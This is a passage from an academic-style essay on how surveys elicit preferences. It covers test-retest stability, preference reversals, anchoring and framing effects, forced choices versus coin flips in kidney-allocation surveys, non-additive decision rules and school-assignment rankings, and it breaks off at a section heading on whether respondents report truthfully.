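Economists have a standard test for whether preferences changed between survey waves or answers only became more or less noisy. In *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016) apply it to a Swiss survey about water pollution. They first fit a separate model to each wave. Then they fit one model to both waves, with the same weights but a different sensitivity (the β of the earlier section) in each. If the joint model fits significantly worse, they reject the idea that only the noise changed. Otherwise, they test whether sensitivity differed between the waves.

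In the wind farm survey, the weights differed even after this correction. Yet when Liebe and colleagues converted them into amounts people would pay, only one feature showed a significant change. In the Swiss survey, payments calculated from choices changed significantly over two years, while those that people stated directly did not. Such tests normally pool all respondents, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out and go undetected. They also include only the people who return. Of 1,000 Swiss respondents, 304 returned after six months and 245 after two years, and unobserved factors that made people more likely to return were associated with lower stated payments.

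Response stability ignores the order of a person's answers, even though the order matters. A respondent who chose A in the first eight of ten sessions and B in the last two scores 80 per cent, and seems to have had a change of mind. A respondent who chose B only in the second and seventh sessions gets the same score, but those two answers look like noise.

Asking the same question three times gives a rough test of whether changed answers reflect random error or lasting changes of mind. Suppose a respondent departs from her usual answer with probability e, independently each time. Her answer changes between the first two occasions with probability 2e(1 − e). It changes and then changes back if she answers usual, unusual, usual or the reverse, which has probability (1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e). So exactly half of all changes would be reversed on the third occasion, whatever e is and however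 much it varies between people, whereas none would be reversed if every change were a lasting change of mind.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of their participants a third time. People who had switched sides between the first two waves had about five times the odds of switching again, and the researchers conclude that the changes did not generally persist. Their numbers support only a weaker conclusion, because some of the changes probably did persist for at least another week. Combined with the overall switching rates, those odds imply that roughly a third of the early switchers went back, compared with about 9 per cent of the others switching for the first time. About half of the early switchers would have gone back if answers were pure noise, and none if the changes were lasting. This estimate is rough because the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between people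 and dilemmas, and because some participants moved to the midpoint.

Even a lasting change of answer need not have a reason behind it. Only 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for fewer than a fifth of the switches. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. People may forget or fail to notice why they changed their answers, but these results give little evidence that reflection explains most switches.

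Even when a respondent's answers change in a clear pattern, choices alone can't show whether the change is an error or reflects a preference, the same ambiguity described in the earlier section. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the two most stable groups came to rely more on a single feature over the sessions. They may have been tired and looked only at the feature that mattered most to them. Or they may have begun with a *constructed preference*, meaning one that they formed while answering, and gradually worked out what they cared about. A respondent who stops attending to waiting time gives the same answers in both cases, but a hospital should ignore the change if it came from tiredness and respect it if the respondent worked out what they cared about.

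Holding sessions on different days could help researchers work out why a respondent simplifies. Tiredness within a session should lift by the next day, so a respondent who simplifies towards the end of each session and recovers at the start of the next is probably tired. Boredom with the whole study would not lift overnight, and researchers could learn about it only from the respondent.

### Fitting preferences that change

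Repeating questions is the simplest remedy, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* recommends it for difficult questions with serious consequences. If a respondent gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, the majority of three independent answers matches it about 95 per cent of the time. This takes two extra questions that could have covered other patients. Repetition does little for someone who gives her usual answer only about 50 per cent of the time, because her majority answer is mostly luck, but it does reveal how inconsistent she is. Unlike the statistical remedies, it also requires no assumption about why her answers vary.

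Keswani and colleagues list several of these methods. One gives more weight to recent answers. This suits a respondent who has changed her mind, but it discards information if she hasn't. If each of five sessions counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 2.8 equally weighted sessions. If she simplified because she was tired, the method gives the most weight to the answers she gave when she was most tired.

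Noise-robust fitting makes the opposite assumption, that some answers are random flips of the true ones, and limits their influence. This is appropriate for lapses of attention. But suppose a respondent put years of life first in the early sessions and waiting time first in the later ones. A method that treats her preferences as fixed must either count half of her answers as errors or fit a compromise between two views she never held at the same time.

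A third family of models treats the respondent as still learning what she wants, and aims for the preference she will eventually reach. It fits the idea of constructed preferences best, and it can explain why early answers are less reliable without discarding them. It also assumes the most, because the researcher needs to know how people learn from answering questions and has to suppose that this learning ends in a stable preference. The participants who used many features in every session showed no sign of settling, and two weeks of choices can't show whether they were still working out a view or thought each case too complicated for a fixed rule.

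Nobody has yet shown how to choose between these methods for an individual respondent. People in the same sample may need different methods, so applying one to everyone would misinterpret some of their answers. Even if researchers correctly identify why a respondent's answers differ, no fitting method can decide which answer to follow. If she changed her mind for reasons she still accepts, her later answer has more authority. If she can't give a reason for the change, the later answer has no more authority than the earlier one, and a hospital that follows it is letting the date of the survey determine which patient it chooses.

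## Answers that depend on how the question is put

A respondent can contradict herself within minutes if a researcher asks about the same preference in two ways. Elicitation studies assume *procedure invariance*, meaning that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same ranking of the alternatives. In the kidney survey, for example, a researcher could ask the respondent to choose between patient A, who would gain more years of life, and patient B, who has waited four years longer. Or he could ask how much longer patient B would need to have waited than patient A for the two to have an equal claim. If she answers six years, B's four extra years are not enough, so she should choose A when asked directly.

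A related assumption, *description invariance*, is that the ranking doesn't depend on the words used to describe the same alternatives. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews two decades of evidence that neither assumption holds and points out that a utility function can't represent preferences that violate them.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known violation comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. One of their pairs was:

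- a safer bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1;
- a riskier bet, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet, but when asked for her lowest selling prices, says $3.80 for the safer bet and $6 for the riskier one. If these prices reflect what each bet is worth to her, she prefers the riskier bet, but her choice implies the opposite. This is called *preference reversal*.

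Participants in all three of Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments first chose between the bets in each pair and later priced every bet separately. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Participants | Price requested | Bets played | Of those choosing the safer bet, share pricing the riskier one higher | Of those choosing the riskier bet, share pricing the safer one higher |
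|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. In the first experiment, people who chose the safer bet rated the strength of their preference at about 3.1 out of 4, whether or not the prices they later gave contradicted that choice.

The third experiment was designed to rule out carelessness. Participants made every choice and named every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. A roulette wheel then produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the participant's price, the experimenter bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise, the participant played it. Under this rule, people do best by naming exactly what the bet is worth to them.

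Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random errors could explain the results. Suppose a share p of answers comes from people who truly prefer the safer bet, and that errors in choosing and pricing are independent. The proportions in the four possible combinations of answers then determine p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25. The three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits. The third result is the least secure because the significance test treats 84 answers from 14 people as independent.

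In a later experiment in a Las Vegas casino, 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet in one typical pair set a higher price on the riskier one. College students' inexperience with gambling therefore can't be the whole explanation.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit these results as a problem for economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including weak incentives, strategic bargaining and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They let participants say they were indifferent, and compared a group paid according to its decisions with a group paid a flat amount. The flat-pay group reversed 56 per cent of its choices of the safer bet, and the group with incentives reversed 70 per cent.

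Incentives neither removed the effect nor clearly strengthened it, although readers often take the result to mean that they made it stronger. The paid group also chose the safer bet less often, and as a share of all choices, these reversals were about 27 per cent without incentives and 25 per cent with them.

### Why the method of asking matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They adjust too little, which inflates the price of the riskier bet most because it needs the largest adjustment. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

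Their second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, the ratio between the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the riskier bet higher (0.55), but hardly at all with how many chose the safer one (−0.03). The difference between the possible losses was strongly related to choices but not to prices.

According to a later version of the explanation, a feature gets more weight when it is measured in the same units as the answer, as prizes and prices are both measured in dollars. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. The effect also appears without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent took the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

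A reversal could also come from cyclic preferences of the kind discussed earlier. To tell these two causes apart, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sum of cash between the person's two prices in *The causes of preference reversal*. For the person who prices the bets at $3.80 and $6, the sum might be $5.

| Riskier bet or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | Explanation of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier bet | $5 | Her choices form a cycle |
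| $5 | $5 | She priced the riskier bet too high |
| Riskier bet | Safer bet | She priced the safer bet too low |
| $5 | Safer bet | Both prices were off |

Only 10 per cent of reversals fell in the first row, and nearly two-thirds fell in the second. These shares are approximate, because a slip in one choice can move a person to a different row, but they suggest that most reversals involve a conflict between choosing and pricing. "Too high" means only that a person's price disagrees with her choices. The test can't show which of the two is her real preference.

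Choices have their own bias, because people tend to favour the alternative that is better on the most important feature. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, in which the one that saved more lives cost $55 million and also cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked it. Other groups were asked to fill in a missing figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who said that the programme saving more lives should cost $40 million, for instance, would presumably reject it at $55 million. Only 4 per cent gave figures that implied they favoured it.

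The same could happen in kidney surveys, which almost always ask respondents to make choices. If respondents consider years of life the most important feature, they may give it more weight when choosing than when asked how many years of waiting make up for a year of life. Collecting more choices wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, particularly when the alternatives are complex and unfamiliar. They use shortcuts rather than consult a complete ranking in their heads, and different questions encourage different shortcuts, such as starting from a prominent number or looking for a good reason to prefer one option.

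An experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2003 is often cited as strong evidence for this view. Students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay it for various products, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered about $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest about $16. An irrelevant starting number that changes an answer is called an *anchor*. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cheaper trackball, so they seem to have ranked the products even if they had no firm idea of how much they would pay.

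Later results were weaker. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation and found very small effects with common goods and none with lotteries. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, used anchors of 5p, 25p and £1.25 for the price of drinking an unpleasant liquid and found no significant effect. He suggests this was because he asked people to accept or reject listed prices, whereas Ariely and colleagues asked them to name one. Anchors can therefore affect answers, but researchers can't assume that any arbitrary number will have a large effect.

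Another possibility is that people have fixed utilities but combine them differently in different tasks. Mellers, Weber and colleagues (1995), in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, attribute reversals between choices and ratings to changes in strategy or in the weights on each feature. So a reversal doesn't prove that the person had no preference beforehand. But this is little help to a hospital that wanted to learn the weights.

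### Discovered preferences

Plott (1996), in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, proposes instead that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. On this view, a first answer to an unfamiliar question may be wrong, and errors should fade as people gain experience and see the consequences of their decisions.

Experiments show that people can learn to answer more consistently. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews studies in which experimenters ran money pumps on people who gave inconsistent answers. Participants soon stopped reversing their preferences, and they remained more consistent on new bets, including hypothetical ones. In one version, explaining the money pump with made-up examples was enough to stop the reversals.

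This is weak evidence for discovery, because someone can avoid losing money by making her answers consistent in any direction. She may lower her price for the riskier bet because she now understands how little she wants it, or only because the experimenter punished her for the higher price. Similarly, of the 11 participants who had reversed in Lichtenstein and Slovic's own interviews, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about the money pump, while two insisted that both answers were right.

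Markets without such penalties give a better test. Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets and found that the gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had seen reversals decline in repeated auctions. But as Loomes and colleagues note, participants' asking prices in that experiment followed earlier market prices. The auctions set the market price at the second-lowest asking price, so copying it would lower most people's prices. If copying lowered prices more for the riskier bet than for the safer one, reversals would decline even if participants had learned nothing about their own preferences.

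Tufano designed an experiment to separate discovery from this kind of copying. He randomly assigned 200 people to 32 small markets, where they stated how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. The middle asking price became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price. Each market ran for six rounds. All participants had tasted the mixture beforehand, so they could learn little from other people's prices about how much they would dislike it.

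If people were discovering preferences they already had, the average asking price should have stayed about the same across markets, because people were assigned to markets at random. If they were copying, each market should have settled around its own early prices. Differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in asking prices in the first round, about what random assignment would produce, and 57 per cent by the sixth. Prices had become more alike within each market and more different between markets, as expected if people were copying rather than discovering their preferences.

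This is good evidence that practice can create a preference as well as reveal one, although six rounds with one strange drink can't show how often that happens. *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, adds a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, a person's choices can become consistent with a stable ranking that is not her true one, and she may never correct it. This is most likely for things she rarely encounters. Few people ever allocate a kidney, and survey respondents never learn that they have chosen the wrong patient, so they get little of the feedback they need to discover their preferences.

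### Surveys that put a price on public goods

To decide how much protecting the environment is worth, governments use *contingent valuation* surveys, which ask people what they would pay for something like cleaner air. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of participants chose better air quality over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. A government would therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it asked people to choose or to name a price.

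*Scope insensitivity* is a related problem, in which people offer about the same amount however much they would get for it. In 1993 Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in waste-oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That is about 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Critics such as Daniel Kahneman concluded that people were expressing an attitude towards saving birds rather than valuing a particular number of them.

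Defenders reply that this survey was badly designed. The researchers interviewed people in shopping centres and described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of the bird population, so the three versions may have sounded nearly the same. In a 1997 review, the economist Richard Carson found that most surveys that tested for scope detected a difference. But these tests only require a statistically significant difference, and with enough respondents, an increase from $80 to $88 for a hundred times as many birds would be enough. Economists also can't tell from theory how large the increase should be, because people may care less about each additional bird.

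Another defence is that such anomalies in general are errors in stating preferences, in which case standard theory could still be right about the underlying preferences. Braga and Starmer (2005) examine this possibility in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, but Tufano's results make it harder to assume. Poe, in *Behavioral Anomalies in Contingent Values and Actual Choices*, defends surveys by arguing that many of the same anomalies occur in actual choices. This answers the charge that surveys produce the anomalies. But if actual choices also depend on how the decision is presented, a government can't determine which value to use by checking that survey answers match them.

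### Moral questions and feedback for AI

Wording can change moral choices even when the outcomes are identical. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble that would save everyone or no one. When they said that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 per cent preferred it.

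Developers of language models can collect human feedback by asking people to rate each response separately or to choose between two. In 2023 Bansal, Dang and Grover found that the preferences implied by the two methods disagreed about 60 per cent of the time, for both human and AI raters. Some disagreement is expected, because people may give two responses the same score but still prefer one of them side by side. But the format also affected which models seemed best, because models trained on comparisons did better than models trained on ratings when the researchers evaluated them by comparisons, but not when they evaluated them by ratings.

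Language models used in place of people also give answers that depend on how a question is worded. In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave moral dilemmas to both and found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question to make "no" mean the opposite action could reverse their advice. Human participants didn't show this general tendency.

### Asking in more than one way

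The most direct remedy is to use several procedures with the same respondents. A survey on kidney allocation could ask respondents to choose between patients, then ask how much extra waiting time would give two patients equal priority. If the choices imply that a year of waiting is worth two years of life and the second method implies that it is worth one, the researcher can check whether the hospital's decision would be the same at either value. Often it will be, but if it isn't, the survey alone can't settle the decision, and someone has to judge which answer should count. Agreement between procedures is reassuring only if they don't share a bias, so asking for choices in two slightly different layouts is a weak check.

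Practice rounds show whether an inconsistency comes from confusion about the task, but they can also teach respondents what the researcher seems to expect. One safeguard, suggested by Tufano's design, is to give randomly assigned groups different practice examples and compare their final answers. If the groups give similar answers, the practice probably helped people work out their views. If each group's answers move towards its own examples, the practice shaped those answers.

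Researchers can also randomise wording and order across respondents. This is inexpensive and measures the average effect of framing, though it can miss effects that push different people in opposite directions. Randomising doesn't remove the framing effect. Averaging the two versions of the disease question gives 47 per cent support for the certain programme, but that figure depends on using the two wordings equally often.

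Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic go further and recommend that surveys openly help people build their values. The researcher breaks a decision into parts, asks about each one and helps respondents combine them. In the kidney case, a respondent might first decide whether dependents should matter, then how to weigh waiting time against years of life, and only then look at particular patients. This lets others see and challenge the reasoning behind an answer. It also gives the researcher more influence over the result, because the researcher chooses which parts to ask about and in what order.

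## Forced choices and fixed feature weights

Even a carefully worded question can leave out the answer a respondent would have given. Most kidney surveys make respondents pick one of two patients, so researchers record a preference whether or not the respondent has one. Researchers usually also assume that respondents choose by giving each feature a fixed weight and comparing the patients' totals.

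### Indifference, incomparability and indecision

A respondent who doesn't want to choose between patients A and B may be indifferent. She may also find them *incomparable*, meaning that neither patient's claim is stronger but the two aren't equal. Or she may be undecided because she hasn't worked out which claim is stronger. Incomparability violates completeness, but indecision doesn't necessarily, since she may have a ranking that she doesn't yet know.

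The *small-improvement test* distinguishes indifference from incomparability and indecision. Suppose a respondent prefers neither A nor B, and we replace A with A+, who is identical except that he would gain one more year of life. If she was indifferent, she should prefer A+ to B, because A+ is better than A and A is as good as B. If she prefers A+ to A but still can't rank A+ against B, she didn't consider A and B equal.

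For example, suppose she thinks a year of waiting counts for at least one year of life and at most three, but has no more precise view. Patient A would gain 10 more years of life than B, and B has waited 5 years longer. A is ahead by 5 years if a year of waiting counts for one year of life, but B is ahead by 5 if it counts for three, so she can't rank them. If A would gain 11 more years instead, the leads would be 6 and 4, and she still couldn't rank them. She could if B had waited only 3 years longer, because his extra wait would count for at most nine years of life, so she would choose A.

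A forced choice hides the range of weights that the respondent considers reasonable. If she picks A, the researcher concludes that a year of waiting counts for less than two years of life. If she picks B, the researcher concludes that it counts for more. Either answer rules out half of her range.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Robert Aumann (1962) called completeness perhaps the most questionable assumption of utility theory. He showed that without it, under otherwise standard assumptions about choices between gambles, there is still a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever of two options a person prefers. But a higher number no longer implies a preference. In the example, counting each year of waiting as two years of life matches every preference the respondent has, but it also ranks A+ above B, which she does not. To preserve the gaps in her ranking,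 a researcher has to keep the whole range from one to three and credit her with a preference only where every value in the range gives the same ranking.

The test doesn't always show why a respondent has no ranking. She may fail to prefer A+ to B because she overlooks small differences, like the coffee drinker with her grains of sugar. In that case she should prefer A+ once the improvement is somewhat larger, whereas incomparability can persist after a large improvement. In the example, it persists until A's advantage exceeds 15 years. An undecided respondent may also fail the test, because adding a year doesn't help her work out which claim was stronger. More time or information might help her decide, but it wouldn't remove incomparability.

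Repeated forced choices are a poor substitute for letting a respondent decline to choose. If she always picks A+ over A but splits her choices evenly between A+ and B, she may find A+ and B incomparable. But her feature weights may instead vary from one question to the next, and this preference noise produces nearly the same pattern.

### Letting respondents flip a coin

In the first study in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), people answered 15 questions about patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. One group of 60 had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could avoid choosing by flipping a coin, and did so in about 30 per cent of their answers.

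If people flip a coin only when they are indifferent, they should split evenly when they have to choose. A researcher could then ignore the coin flips or count each as half a vote for each patient, depending on the comparison. Neither method reproduced the answers of the group that had to choose.

| Group | Coin flips | Votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | None | 83% |
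| Could flip a coin | Ignored | 89% |
| Could flip a coin | Split evenly | 77% |

If the groups were otherwise alike, these figures imply that people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when they had to choose. Many of them therefore leaned towards one patient but preferred to leave the decision to chance. Both differences are statistically significant in the researchers' test, but the test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which makes them look more certain than they are.

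On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a utility gap of 2.2, a strong preference. Yet 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Nearly everyone can slightly prefer the same patient because of such a small difference without thinking that it should decide who gets a kidney.

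Respondents may also choose the coin flip deliberately, some because they believe that both patients deserve an equal chance and others because they want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. In a second study, the researchers tested five explanations for coin flips against answers to 40 random pairs of patients. Each explanation assigns a score to every possible answer, and Gumbel noise turns the scores into probabilities. For example, the explanation that people flip when the utilities are close gives patient A a score of u(A) − u(B), patient B a score of u(B) − u(A), and the coin a fixed score λ. If u(A) − u(B) = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the respondent picks A 33 per cent of the time, B 22 per cent and the coin 45 per cent.

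The researchers fitted every model to half of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The table counts the people for whom each model predicted best. It leaves out 26 people who had the option to flip a coin but never did.

| Model | Could flip (106 people) | Had to choose (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when the utilities are close | 29 | 26 |
| Flips when the utilities are far apart | 11 | 31 |
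| Flips when both utilities are low | 8 | 1 |
| Flips when both utilities are high | 22 | 1 |
| Flips unless one patient is better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logistic model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation fits everyone, and the differences in fit are small. For the median person who had the option to flip a coin, the "both high" model gave her actual answers an average probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the "close" model, 41 per cent for the standard logistic model and 33 per cent for guessing. The neural network predicted some people best but did slightly worse than guessing for the median person, probably because it overfitted 20 answers.

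Among people who had to choose, the two most successful models contradict each other and fit about equally well, so we can't infer much from their success about why anyone would rather not choose. Both models double the effect of a utility gap on a forced choice. Most of the other models couldn't compensate with larger weights because the researchers capped the size of each weight, and this technical difference may explain why the two models did better.

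The "better on every feature" model did worst among people who could flip. It uses only a patient's worst feature, so no advantage on other features can make up for one disadvantage. Its poor performance is evidence against that rule, but not against incomparability in general. None of the models describes a respondent who has a range of acceptable weights and chooses when one patient's advantage is large enough.

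### Coin flips by language models

Using language models in place of human respondents may conceal indecision altogether. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put 14 of these kidney questions to language models from 2024 and 2025, and found that they chose to flip a coin significantly less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. Most models also rarely declined to choose a patient when the researchers offered other wordings, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The researchers tried these wordings only on language models, although human answers would help show why people flip coins.

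They also trained four models on 3,960 answers from the second study by McElfresh and colleagues. These models flipped coins often, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the flips that people made. Some errors were unavoidable, because the training data didn't identify the person answering, and people differ in how readily they flip. A separate decision tree for each person, fitted to 20 of their answers, correctly predicted 71 per cent of the other 20. People's answers, including their coin flips, therefore follow patterns that a model can partly learn.

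### What a weighted sum gets wrong

In a weighted sum, each additional unit of a feature, such as one more dependent, adds the same amount to a patient's score. Suppose a respondent thinks that having dependents is worth six extra years of life but doesn't care how many there are. If a survey shows patients with 0, 1, 2 and 3 dependents equally often, a least-squares fit to her valuations gives a weight of 1.8 years per dependent.

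| Difference between patients | Value to her, in years | Value in the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent instead of 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 3 dependents instead of 1 | 0 | 3.6 |

The fitted weight ranks a patient without dependents above a mother of one if the patient would gain four more years, but the respondent would choose the mother. The weight also depends on which patients the survey includes. It would be zero if every patient had at least one dependent, and six if none had more than one.

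Now suppose that she gives no weight to age itself, and that dependents matter to her only if the patient is young, because his children are then likely to be young too. If the survey includes the four patients below equally often, the best-fitting weights are three years for being young and three for having dependents. Only the differences between scores matter.

| Patient | Her valuation | Fitted score |
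|---|---|---|
| Age 30, with dependents | 6 | 4.5 |
| Age 30, without dependents | 0 | 1.5 |
| Age 60, with dependents | 0 | 1.5 |
| Age 60, without dependents | 0 | −1.5 |

The fit puts the 30-year-old without dependents three years ahead of the 60-year-old without dependents, though she considers them equal. An extra term for young patients with dependents would fix this, but a study with eight features has 28 pairs that might interact, and it collects only a few dozen answers from each person.

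In *The Additive Fallacy*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (1988) argues that adding up separate contributions is also a doubtful account of morality itself. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If both acts seem equally wrong, they conclude that the factor never matters. Kagan objects that this follows only if each factor makes its own contribution regardless of the others. The difference between killing and letting die, for instance, might matter in most cases but not in self-defense. Factors might multiply instead of adding up, so that one factor makes no difference when another is zero.

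A researcher makes the same inference when she compares patients who differ in a single feature. If she asked the respondent above about two 60-year-olds, one with dependents and one without, she would wrongly conclude that dependents don't matter to the respondent. A weighted sum can reproduce a ranking based on multiplication if every factor is positive, because adding the factors' logarithms gives the same ranking. This doesn't work when one factor can be zero and cancel another, because zero has no logarithm.

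### How people decide kidney cases

Interviews suggest that people use such rules. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the American public which features should count and had them explain their choices in three comparisons. Two of the comparisons were controversial pairs that people had answered inconsistently in the earlier research on stability. Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature.

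- Three counted dependents only as none or any.
- Seven ignored differences they considered small, such as two years of waiting.
- Two counted child dependents only if the children or the patient were young.
- On difficult choices, eight relied on one prominent feature and four added up points for each patient.

Participants' reasons for valuing a feature affected how they used it. Some valued waiting time because they thought it fair to put those who had waited longest first, which suggests that every year counts. Others worried about the danger of long dialysis and counted waiting time only from about five years. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing.

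If a respondent considers only whether a patient has dependents, and not how many, each patient still has a utility, and the researcher only needs a better formula. But a respondent who ignores small differences can make choices that form the cycles described earlier, which no formula that scores each patient separately can represent.

Participants' accounts of their own weights are weaker evidence. One said that waiting time got more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. Someone whose weights change could say this, but so could someone with fixed weights, because waiting time decides the choice when the other differences are small. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five strategies, many said that adding weighted features was closest to their own, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. The interviews show that some people describe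 non-additive rules, but with only 20 participants, we can't tell how common these rules are or how often they would change a hospital's decision.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), including several of the same researchers, present a model for such rules. The model first learns how a respondent edits each feature, for example by considering only whether there are any dependents, or by giving each extra year of life less weight than the one before. The edit may depend on other features, such as age. A fixed rule, often Bradley-Terry, then combines the edited features. The researchers report that the model predicts kidney decisions at least as accurately as earlier models. This accuracy doesn't show that people reason as the model describes, since the voting-district results showed that good predictions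 can come with the wrong utilities. But a respondent can read the learned rules and say whether they match her own.

Cousins and colleagues also assume in their model that the probability of choosing a over c is determined by the probabilities of choosing a over b and b over c. Some interviewees would violate this assumption. For example, in two different trios of patients, someone who ignores small differences in survival may always choose a over b and b over c, yet choose a over c in one trio and c over a in the other.

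### Ranking only the schools on offer

A respondent may have clear preferences between the alternatives but no way to say what she needs. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied the system that San Francisco introduced in 2011 to assign children to public schools. Families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm tried to satisfy the rankings within each school's capacity. In 2018 the district voted to redesign the system because many families were dissatisfied and it had failed to produce diverse classrooms or equal access to good schools.

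Robertson and Salehi reject three assumptions behind the system:

- *Each person has fixed preferences over the available options.* Parents spent a lot of time researching schools and relied heavily on what they heard from other parents. White, wealthier parents said that their peers strongly favoured the same few schools.
- *Those preferences express all of a person's relevant values and needs.* Some families had no car, no school bus and no time for a long journey. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in underserved neighbourhoods, which families couldn't request by ranking existing schools.
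- *Some way of combining the preferences shows what is best for the group.* Even if every child had received a first choice, the schools would still have been heavily segregated by race and income.

The evidence against the assumption about values and needs is the most useful for survey design. A family may rank a school low because of its teaching or because of the journey, and the district can't tell which from the ranking. A bus route would help only if the problem is the journey. The evidence on segregation suggests that even perfectly accurate rankings can conflict with a district's goal of integration, so better elicitation wouldn't remove the conflict.

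Similarly, survey respondents who must choose which of two patients gets a kidney can't say that the hospital should recruit more donors, or that it should never have listed a patient's criminal record.

### The cost of richer answers

Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, help decide which groups of children get priority, and discuss the system's goals in public. All of this takes effort. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Nguyen and colleagues find from 27 interviews in two school districts that parents with fewer resources already face greater barriers to expressing their needs through a ranked list. A more demanding format could widen that gap unless the district also provides help.

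Asking for weights also brings back the assumption that people add up fixed weights. The kidney interviewees couldn't state precise weights. Robertson and colleagues also describe an experiment on dividing up tasks, in which people found it hard to quantify their preferences and relied on error-prone shortcuts.

Researchers can learn more from a kidney survey with less effort. After each forced choice, they could ask whether the respondent would rather have flipped a coin. Together, the two answers would record which patient she leans toward and whether she is reluctant to act on that leaning. If she says yes to the coin, a follow-up could ask whether the patients seem equal, she can't compare them, she needs more information or she doesn't want to be the one who decides. At the rate in the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, a survey of 40 questions would need about 12 follow-ups. Respondents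 might learn to say no to avoid the follow-ups, so it would be better to ask for reasons on only a few randomly chosen questions.

The extra question could change what a hospital does. If most respondents would rather flip a coin to choose between patients who differ by one drink a week, the hospital could draw lots in such cases. If the hospital used only forced choices, it would see near-unanimous support for the lighter drinker.

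## Whether respondents report their preferences truthfully

Asking respondents whether they would rather flip a coin, like any other survey question, helps only if they answer honestly. A respondent who favours patient B may still pick A because she wants to influence what the hospital does with the results, worries about how choosing B would make her look, hasn't read the question, or is wrong about which patient she favours.

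### Answers meant to influence the result

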